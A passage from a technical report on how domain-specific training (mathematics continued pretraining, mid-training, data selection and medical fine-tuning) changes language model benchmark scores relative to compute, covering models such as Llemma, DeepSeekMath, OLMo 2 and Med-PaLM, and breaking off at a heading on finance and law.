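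The team next fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Three passes over the mathematics problems used about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining of a model that had seen 2 trillion. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, often from scores no better than guessing, and the gap between the two groups shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance. On MMLU the older models were ahead by that half point, and giving the newer models a better choice of training settings put them only half a point ahead instead.

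A ceiling on the scores can't explain this, because the tuned models still differed widely from one another and compute predicted their MMLU scores better than before.

The team also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of older models. This raised the copies' scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' advantage. When the team then gave the copies and the originals the full fine-tuning, the difference between them fell to 0.6 points.

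Another experiment separated knowledge from practice with the question format. ARC and HellaSwag test school science and common sense. They usually use cloze evaluation, in which the model isn't shown the options and its answer is the one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format. Rewriting the questions as multiple choice, with the model picking a letter, gave newer models a lead of 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Giving MMLU in cloze form cut their lead on that test from 6.8 points to 0.8. On this evidence, newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but knew little more for a given amount of compute.

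The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Two hundred million tokens of mathematics problems may teach some mathematics as well as the form of the test. The older models caught up, but the experiment can't show how much of their gain was new skill.

The tuning also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. Afterwards, scores in all three families rose with compute along much the same line. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far models released after November 2023 had raised the best score at each level of compute. When all models received the same tuning, this gain was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K.

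Compute-equivalent gains are meaningless where scores stay flat as compute grows, and giving every model the same fine-tuning helps with this problem. Untuned older models did no better than guessing on MMLU below about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they started to improve at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less compute. A straight line then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%. If researchers tune the models at every size, they can use such a line to estimate compute differences with some confidence. However, these estimates compare base models after tuning and no longer measure how much the tuning itself added.

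The adjustment closed less of the gap on harder tests. The advantage of newer models fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the most difficult problems in MATH. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant. A mismatch in format may partly explain this, since the tuning questions mostly had four options and contained few LaTeX formulas. When the team cut MMLU Pro to four options, the adjusted gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The newer models may also have been slightly better at hard problems in ways that this tuning can't reproduce.

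These models date from 2022 to mid-2024, and later ones have had more such training. Estimates of what fine-tuning adds to an untuned model, like those for Minerva and Codex, are therefore hard to repeat with current base models. A small gain today may mean only that the developer has already done the fine-tuning.

### Better data as a multiplier of compute

Minerva's gain came from data, and developers can improve pretraining data too. Researchers have made several recent attempts to express the gain from better pretraining data as a multiple of compute.

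They start from a broader trend, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates: a halving every eight months from the research organisation Epoch AI, a fourfold reduction per year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold reduction per year from a study of open models. The three roughly agree, but according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of those assumptions could change them by almost a factor of ten. It adds that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

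Two papers seem to disagree about where the progress came from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer that language models now use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between parameters and training tokens, but largely leaves the study of data to future work. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* bases the claim in its title on experiments with small models.

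OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* quotes the design of those experiments, which cover 2019 to 2025. They use a new public recipe for building and training a model and a new public collection of text from each year, so the effect of better recipes can be separated from that of better text. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears because the period begins after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM. Better data may have contributed most of the progress since that large design change.

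The essay warns that its data gains might matter less for larger models. It also argues that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites larger claims for individual datasets, including a roughly 8-fold gain in token efficiency for FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, and 7.7 times faster training for BeyondWeb, which rephrases web documents. It also cites the open model OLMo 3, which matches Qwen-3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The OLMo 3 comparison is weak evidence for the effect of data alone, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much besides their training text.

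Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* takes a compute multiplier of 6 to 9 from such results and argues that open projects should spend at least 80% of their compute on data. The multiplier then applies only to the remaining 20%, so a project that did this would get the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.8 times its original budget from the first model. The larger return would have to come from reusing the data, and Idahl argues that data keeps its value across several generations of models.

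The practitioner's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also argues that better data outweighs nearly all recent changes in method, and that analyses based on compute alone miss this. But "better" usually means better for a particular set of tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat choosing pretraining data by its effect on test scores as a form of training on the test task. Part of a sixfold or eightfold gain may therefore come from practice for the tests. Giving the models trained on the old and new data the same fine-tuning before comparing them would test this.

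## From separate mathematics models to mid-training (2023-2026)

Google released neither Minerva nor its training data, so other developers had to reproduce its training method themselves. Four projects did so in 2023 and 2024, each using a different approach to get more out of mathematical text. By 2025, developers of general models were including a similar stage in their own training. This changed what "base model" means and made the effect of the extra training harder to measure.

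### Four successors to Minerva

Each project took an existing model and continued its pretraining on mathematics:

| Model | Started from | Extra tokens | Compute share | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200 billion | 8% | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50 billion | 2% | 12.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 500 billion | about 12% | 12.5% | 36.2% |
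| Rho-1 7B | Mistral 7B | 15 billion | unknown | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | about 700 billion | unknown | 44.2% | 50.4% |

The scores are for single attempts with a few example problems in the prompt. The teams used different prompts and grading, and Rho-1's developers tested only on the 500 problems in MATH-500, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

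Llemma's contribution was an open dataset of 55 billion tokens, Proof-Pile-2, which its developers at Princeton University, the research group EleutherAI and other institutions released along with the models. According to *Llemma*, the dataset holds 29 billion tokens of research papers, 15 billion of web pages from OpenWebMath and 11 billion of mathematical code. The models started from Code Llama, which had already been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Llemma 7B beat Code Llama 34B on MATH by 18.0% to 12.2%, which puts its compute-equivalent gain above 4.5 even after counting the extra training.

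The Chinese company DeepSeek looked for more mathematics on the web. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, describe a search that ran in rounds:

1. They trained a small classifier to tell 500,000 pages of OpenWebMath from 500,000 other web pages.
2. They ran it over 40 billion pages from Common Crawl and kept the highest-scoring ones.
3. They listed the websites where it had kept more than 10% of the pages, and marked by hand which sections of those sites were mathematical.
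4. They added the pages it had missed in those sections to its training examples and started again.

Four rounds produced 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as much as Minerva's web data. The team stopped there because nearly 98% of the fourth round's data had already turned up in the third.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained separately on each dataset for 150 billion tokens, scored 13.6% on MATH with the new data, 11.2% with Proof-Pile-2 and 8.9% with OpenWebMath. Each run used the same compute, so the difference comes from the data, including how often the smaller datasets had to be repeated.

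Training on research papers alone had little effect. A 28-billion-token collection of papers raised the small model's score from 3.0% to 3.4% and lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.5% to 11.1%. Papers had made up nearly half of Minerva's training mixture and about half of Proof-Pile-2. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help alongside other data or in larger models.

The final DeepSeekMath model trained on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new web data. The 12% in the table assumes that the coding model it started from had seen about 4 trillion tokens. DeepSeekMath scored 36.2% on MATH, narrowly beating Minerva 540B, which had 77 times as many parameters.

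### Training on selected tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) got a large gain from far less text. They had noticed that ordinary continued pretraining mostly trains on tokens from which the model learns little. When they trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on OpenWebMath, only 26% of tokens became noticeably easier to predict. Another 51% were already easy, and the rest stayed hard or became harder.

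They therefore fine-tuned a copy of the base model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics and used this reference model to score every token of OpenWebMath:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The model then learned only from the 60% to 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. A random string in a web address is hard for both models to predict, so its excess loss is low and training skips it. A calculation step that only the reference model can predict has a high excess loss.

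Mistral 7B scored 22.2% on MATH after 15 billion tokens of ordinary training and 31.0% with token selection. Its developer has not disclosed how many tokens it used for pretraining, but if the number was 2 trillion, 15 billion would be under 1% of that. Selection also adds compute, because scoring a token takes about a third as much as training on it and the model still has to process the skipped tokens as context. Including the training of the reference model, the total compute is roughly 40% more than for an ordinary run.

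The reference model's training data matters more than the compute. Part of that data came from MetaMath, a dataset built by rewriting the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, so the selection favoured text that resembled the tests. When Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, TinyLlama's MATH score rose from 2.6% to only 5.0%, compared with 14.0% when they used the high-quality reference data.

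The advantage also shrank once both versions of Mistral were fine-tuned on the same 69,000 worked solutions and could then use Python. The lead fell from 8.8 points to 3.4 on MATH and from 24.0 to 3.8 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw gaps close in the same way when they gave every model equal preparation. A short fine-tuning run could apparently also supply much of what selection added.

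### Synthetic data and a stronger starting point

Alibaba used its own models to generate much of its mathematics training data (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*). It used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, its general model, to extract questions and answers from mathematical documents and to generate new ones. It combined these with web pages, code and exam questions into a 700-billion-token dataset and trained Qwen2-Math on it. It then used the largest Qwen2-Math model to generate more data for Qwen2.5-Math, whose dataset exceeds 1 trillion tokens.

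| Size | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| 7B | 44.2% | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| 72B | 51.1% | 60.5% | 66.8% |

The smallest model, Qwen2-Math 1.5B, gained the most. It matched the general 7B model on MATH, which suggests a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 if Alibaba pretrained both sizes on the same number of tokens. The 7B model gained only 6.2 points from about 700 billion tokens, less than Mistral 7B had gained from 15 billion. But Qwen2 7B had started at 44.2%, above DeepSeekMath's final score, presumably because its general pretraining already included a lot of mathematics. On GSM8K, the 72B model's score fell from 89.5% to 89.1%.

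The share for Qwen2-Math is uncertain because Alibaba started from unfinished checkpoints of Qwen2. Alibaba trained the general Qwen2.5 models on at most 18 trillion tokens, so a single pass over the new dataset for Qwen2.5-Math took at least 5.6% as much compute as the general training.

Yang and colleagues also found that MATH's own training set contains many near-copies of its test problems. One training problem is to find the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9. The researchers removed such problems from their training data. Other developers who use the full set train their models on problems very similar to those in the test.

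### The domain stage moves inside general training

Developers of general models now put their best mathematical data into mid-training. This stage usually comes at the end of the run, when developers lower the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters.

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because the institute released its intermediate checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training data that combined strictly filtered web pages, papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with about 11 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic. For the 7B model, the institute ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens, each time in a different order, and averaged the resulting parameters. It used more data for the two larger models.

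| OLMo 2 | Share of pretraining compute | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1% | 3.3% → 43.8% | 26.9% → 44.3% | 31.9 → 43.7 |
| 7B | 4% | 24.1% → 67.5% | 59.8% → 63.7% | 53.0 → 62.9 |
| 13B | 12% | 37.3% → 75.1% | 63.4% → 67.5% | 58.9 → 68.3 |
| 32B | 10% | 56.2% → 78.8% | 72.9% → 74.9% | 66.3 → 73.3 |

After mid-training, the 7B model scored higher on GSM8K than the 32B model had before mid-training, although the 32B model had used nearly seven times as much compute. On MMLU, the mid-trained 7B model only matched the 13B model before mid-training, which had used about 2.3 times as much compute. GSM8K alone accounts for 4.3 of the 9.9 points that the 7B model gained on the ten-test average.

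Part of the improvement has nothing to do with the new data. The team ran a control in which the 7B model saw 50 billion more tokens of its ordinary pretraining text while the learning rate fell to zero:

| Mid-training data | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | 200 GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining text | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
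| Filtered web text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Lowering the learning rate accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple-choice tests and 2.0 of the 3.3 gained on MMLU. A model needs this step at the end of any training run, so the "before" scores understate what pretraining alone would have achieved. Lowering the rate did not help on GSM8K, where the whole gain came from the data.

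Much less data was enough for that gain. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B checkpoint on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, and its score on the 200 GSM8K problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5%. This training took 0.015% as much compute as pretraining. But the mathematics included GSM8K's own training problems and thousands of copies with different numbers, so the model was trained on problems much like those in the test.

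Another trial suggests that the form of the data mattered. The team had a large set of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as Python code. Training on the code left the score at 25.0%. Another model then rewrote the problems and solutions as conversations and worked explanations, and training on those raised the score to 65.5%. The underlying problems came from the same set, so much of the difference probably came from showing the model how to write out a solution in words. The rewriting may also have added some reasoning, and it doubled the number of tokens. The method came from *MIND* (2024), which reports that training on conversations generated from a small collection of mathematical text gave accuracy comparable to training on DeepSeekMath's 120 billion tokens.

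*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the final stage of training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta concluded that the large model could already reason well without such examples. Lack of room to improve might explain the result on GSM8K, where Yang and colleagues list the large model at 89.0%, but not on MATH, where they list it at 53.8%. Meta left these training sets out of the released models' data so that the scores would reflect more general ability. The Allen Institute included the GSM8K training set, so the two families' GSM8K scores measure somewhat different things.

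The next version devoted a smaller share of training to mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion of mid-training, or 1.7% of the total. The mid-training mixture was also broader, with many more code problems, general-knowledge questions and instructions. Compared with the finished OLMo 2 models, the new 7B model improved from 19.1% to 40.0% on MATH and from 16.3% to 49.1% on HumanEval. The pretraining data also changed, so these gains can't be attributed to mid-training alone.

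At 32 billion parameters, mid-training raised the MATH score from 31.0% to 43.8% but lowered the score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, from 62.2% to 53.8%. Other developers can now use the same mid-training stage without designing their own. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training a new model on the same 100-billion-token mixture and on two variants of it, then averaging the three resulting models.

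### Forgetting and its remedies

Concentrating on one field can erase skill in another. Shao and colleagues measured this with their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics, either in sequence or mixed together:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| Code only | 25.0% | 40.0% | 3.6% |
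| Code, then mathematics | 12.2% | 17.0% | 15.3% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% | 12.1% |

The mathematics stage erased the entire gain on HumanEval and most of the gain on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. Mixing code and mathematics data preserved the programming skill but lowered the MATH score by about three points. The team suggests that a model this small may lack the capacity to learn both at once. For the full-size DeepSeekMath, they kept 20% general code in the mixture, and its HumanEval score rose only slightly, from 40.2% to 40.9%.

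Mixing earlier training data back in, called replay, can work in very small amounts. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that 1% of pretraining data in the mixture was enough to stop a model from forgetting its pretraining set. The paper measured forgetting by the loss on general text, so preserving a rare skill might take more replay. Llemma's developers used 5%, substituting a public dataset because Meta had not released Llama 2's training data.

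The learning rate also affects forgetting. It is very low when pretraining ends, so developers who continue the training usually raise it and then lower it again. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this makes a model learn the new data better but forget more of the old. A developer can avoid the second rise by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath. Outside groups usually can't do this because they have only the finished model. Mid-training also avoids the second rise, which is one advantage of moving the stage inside general training.

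Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, limit how much training can change a model. They leave the model's original parameters fixed and learn a correction to some of its matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 builds the correction by multiplying two matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's total.

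*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning reached higher accuracy with less data, while adapters preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. With instruction data, higher-rank adapters closed most of the accuracy gap. Full fine-tuning made high-rank changes to the model's weights, which a low-rank adapter cannot reproduce. This fits the view that continued pretraining on a new field changes more than the style of the model's answers.

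### How much domain text to mix in

A developer could find the best mixture by trial and error, but each trial is a training run. *D-CPT Law* (2024) proposes a formula that predicts the result from a limited number of runs. In the notation of *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, it is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B × w^η ÷ D^β + C ÷ (w + ε)

The loss is measured on one kind of text, either general or domain. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the continued pretraining, and w is that kind of text's share of the mixture. The small constant ε keeps the last term finite when w is zero. The developer fits the other constants separately for each kind of text.

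The last term falls as the share grows, because the model sees more of that text. It falls steeply at first and then levels off. The term with D shrinks as training continues, and shrinks more when the share is large because more of each additional batch is relevant.

Here is a worked example with invented constants. Let the model's size be fixed so that the first two terms add up to 1.0 for domain text and 2.0 for general text. Let η be 1, B ÷ D^β be 0.02 and ε be 0.1, and let C be 0.1 for domain text and 0.05 for general text. The formula then gives:

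| Domain share | Domain loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 2.07 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 2.09 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 1.11 | 2.50 |

Raising the domain share from 10% to 50% lowers the domain loss by 0.32 and raises the general loss by 0.02. Raising it further to 90% lowers the domain loss by only another 0.06 and raises the general loss by 0.16. If the developer will accept a general loss of at most 2.10, the best domain share is about 55%. In the last row, keeping 10% general text instead of none avoids a rise of 0.25 in general loss, which is why even a little replay helps so much, as Bethune and colleagues found.

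*D-CPT Law* also applies the formula to cases where domain data is scarce and extends it to new fields by estimating how learnable each one is. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) likewise finds a power law linking loss to the mixture and the number of training tokens. Both formulas predict loss, which doesn't translate directly into test scores.

*PRISM* (2026) tested this directly by giving an 8-billion-parameter model about 27 billion tokens of mid-training with mathematics alone, mathematics and code, or mathematics, code and science. Mathematics produced the largest gains from any single field. Here too, the balanced mixtures did best at improving reasoning while preserving general abilities.

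### Early or late

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests that domain data helps more when some of it is also mixed into pretraining than when it is used only in fine-tuning. Models with the early exposure did better at every level of replay tested. The proposed reason is that when a field is largely missing from pretraining, fine-tuning has to change the model a lot, which increases forgetting and makes the new learning generalise less well.

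The same paper compares a 1-billion-parameter model that had early exposure with a 3-billion-parameter model that was only fine-tuned. The smaller model takes more compute to train, because it has to be pretrained, but less to run. Early exposure therefore saves compute overall only if people use the model enough.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model, in which training picks up a pattern only if its strength in the data exceeds a threshold. A specialised pattern has strength β in the domain data and zero in pretraining text that lacks it. If the domain data makes up a fraction α of the mixture, the pattern's strength becomes α × β. With a β of 10 and a threshold of 0.2, any share above 2% would be enough. In the paper's experiments, small amounts of early data also helped.

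In Kotha and Liang's work, described earlier, code data worked better late in the pretraining run than in a separate fine-tuning stage. The findings are compatible, because in both cases introducing the domain only after pretraining worked worst. However, Kotha and Liang's models were small, and the best timing may differ for much larger ones.

Developers can include mathematical data in pretraining and then concentrate on mathematics in mid-training, but only if they control the pretraining. Mathematical web pages, mathematical code and academic papers made up just under 3% of OLMo 2's pretraining data, and its mid-training then concentrated on mathematics.

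### What becomes of the compute share

When the domain stage is part of the base model, its share of compute depends on which steps are counted. For OLMo 2 7B, mid-training took 150 billion tokens, or 3.8% of pretraining. Walsh and colleagues also ran 19 small trials, totalling 130 billion tokens, to choose the mathematical data. Including those trials brings the share to about 7%, which still excludes the compute that other models used to write the synthetic problems.

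Someone who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens would report a share of 0.025%. Their "before" score on GSM8K would be 67.5% rather than 24.1%, so neither the share nor the gain they report would include the mathematics stage. If they then improve the model greatly with a thousand worked solutions, part of that improvement is due to mid-training, which prepared the model to learn from them. Few developers release the checkpoints needed to work out how much.

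## Specialist models in medicine, finance and law against newer general models (2023-2026)

Developers of general models added the mathematics stage to their own training, but separate specialist models continued to appear in medicine, finance and law, where they competed with rapidly improving general models. The evidence is best in medicine, because researchers have used the same exam questions since 2022 and one group has compared many medical models directly with the models they were built from.

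### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and its test set has 1,273 questions. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues) reported that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous record. Flan-PaLM is PaLM 540B fine-tuned on general instructions, without a separate medical training stage.

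The team then made Med-PaLM from it by instruction prompt tuning. This method leaves the model's parameters as they are and learns a short sequence of numbers to put in front of each question. The training used only 40 examples from a panel of clinicians, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023). Clinicians then judged long answers to patients' questions:

| | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
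|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

Med-PaLM's reported MedQA score is 67.2%, no better than Flan-PaLM's. Tuning on forty examples greatly improved the answers to patients but not the exam score, as one would expect if the tuning elicited ability the model already had.

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning PaLM 2, Google's next general model, on the tests' own training questions. The researchers used 10,178 questions from MedQA and 182,822 from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. They also added 64 examples of long answers, which made up a quarter of the training mixture, so each was repeated far more often than any exam question.

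With five example questions in the prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. It scored 85.4% when it wrote 11 solutions, read them all, wrote 33 revised ones and submitted the most common answer. A version fine-tuned only on MedQA reached 86.5%. The rise of 19 points since Med-PaLM combines the effects of a better base model, much more fine-tuning and more elaborate prompting, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

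Physicians also preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria, across 1,066 consumer questions. They may have preferred the model's answers partly because they were longer. On a smaller set of questions, the model's median answer was 794 characters long, compared with about 338 for the physicians.

### General models catch up

The first GPT-4 results on medical exams came out on 20 March 2023, six days after Google announced Med-PaLM 2. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, slightly above Med-PaLM 2 with the same kind of prompt, but the difference of about 22 questions could be chance. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by more than 30 points on official licensing-exam questions. In April, the same researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 without its final tuning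 scored 86.1% on MedQA, within half a point of Med-PaLM 2's best result.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, passed that best score in November without training GPT-4 any further. Their procedure, called Medprompt, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a step-by-step solution to each question in the test's training set, and a program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
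2. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their solutions.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

GPT-4 with the Medprompt prompting method scored 90.2% on MedQA, using 5 model calls per question compared with up to 44 for Med-PaLM 2. It matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine multiple-choice tests. Of Medprompt's components, step-by-step solutions contributed most. In a separate trial, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with worked solutions it had written itself and 83.8% with ones clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

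Little of this was specific to medicine. The same procedure raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points on exams in fields such as law, accounting and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical tests. Nori and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the medical questions until the end, and GPT-4 did as well on those as on the rest. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in pretraining.

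The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Medprompt uses the same training questions that Google used for fine-tuning, but looks them up when answering a new question instead of training on them. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, so the comparison can't show whether medical fine-tuning would have helped GPT-4. Nori and colleagues expect that fine-tuning and prompting could work well together.

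Google's specialists regained the lead in 2024 with Med-Gemini, which the company fine-tuned on several medical datasets and connected to web search. In September of that year OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave it the bare questions:

| Date | Model | Kind | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
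| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | general | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, best version | medical | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | general | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini with web search | medical | 91.1% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | general | 96.0% |

Memorized questions are unlikely to explain o1-preview's score, because the model also correctly answered 98.2% of 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which became public after the model's training data ended. Putting five examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-4, made o1-preview perform worse.

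Med-PaLM 2 led for about eight months when models are compared by their best scores, but its lead ended within a week when they are compared using the same kind of prompt. Med-Gemini led by less than a point for less than nine months.

A rough calculation shows why leads are short even when the extra training is worth a lot. Let effective compute mean the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If a specialist starts level with the best general model and then gains from fine-tuning,

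lead in years = log(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

If general developers quadruple their compute each year and also become four times as efficient (the rate that Anthropic's chief executive has estimated), their effective compute grows 16-fold a year. General models would then match a specialist's gain of 5 in about seven months, and a gain of 67, Minerva's lower bound on MATH, in about a year and a half. This calculation assumes those growth rates and a specialist model that is never updated. Its developer could instead repeat the medical training on each new base model, which is worthwhile only if the training still improves the model.

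### Medical models against their own base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the models they were built from. Most of the medical training used research articles from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, or collections of medical questions.

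For every model and test, the team tried up to 11 question formats with 10 sets of three example questions, or up to 110 combinations, on separate validation questions. They then used the combination that worked best for that model. Where a medical model's developers recommended a format, the team kept it. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

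| Medical model against its base model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, both fine-tuned on the test's training set | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
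| Clinical notes, both fine-tuned on the test's training set | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The percentages are shares of all model-test pairs. The knowledge rows leave out three models whose medical training included those datasets. The fourth row uses only three tests per model because most clinical notes were too long to fit into a prompt alongside examples.

A tie means a compute gain of about 1, and a loss means a gain below 1. The same kind of training gave Minerva's smallest model a gain of at least a factor of 67 on MATH.

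Many of the losses had little to do with medicine. When the models had to reply with one of the answer letters, the loss rate on medical knowledge fell from 34.8% to 14.6% without examples and from 38.2% to 14.6% with three. Most of the difference presumably comes from models that rambled, refused or answered ambiguously. The win rate was still low, at 16.9% without examples and 11.2% with three.

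Developers of medical models had usually reported better results, and Jeong and colleagues show how that can happen. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, its win rate on medical knowledge, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Changing the prompt alone took Clinical-Camel-70B from losing more often than it won to winning more often than it lost. On one of the tests, apart from the choice of examples, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

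After the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions, the medical model was never significantly worse on medical knowledge and usually better, by 1.6 points on average. The two medical models built on Llama 3 won less often than most of those built on Llama 2, which is consistent with newer base models already knowing more medicine. The advantage almost disappeared on clinical notes, which are closer to what hospitals need.

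One likely reason for the contrast with Minerva is that further training adds most when the base model has seen little similar text. PubMed articles are mostly ordinary prose, which general training sets can include without special processing, and Jeong and colleagues suspect that the base models had already seen much of this text. PaLM, Minerva's base model, had seen comparatively few intact formulas.

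Newer pretraining could also outweigh the medical stage. On a public leaderboard of medical tests, the general Llama-3-8B beat Meditron-70B, a medical version of Llama-2-70B. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, similar to the roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP used for Llama-2-70B.

These comparisons cover only open models up to 2024 and multiple-choice questions, and the team fine-tuned the language models with low-rank adapters. The exceptions included BioMistral-7B, which never did worse than its base model on medical knowledge, though both scored poorly, and Med42-v1-70B, which outperformed its base model on most of the clinical-note tests.

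Some current medical models are designed to be small and fast rather than to get the highest scores. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model for medical images built from Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. The paper compares 20 models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, including four medical models and Qwen3.5-4B itself, and reports how long each takes to answer. Many earlier medical projects left out the comparison with the original model. Outperforming the other models in this group would matter to a hospital choosing a small model, but it would not show that the medical model is better than the largest general ones.

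### Finance and law

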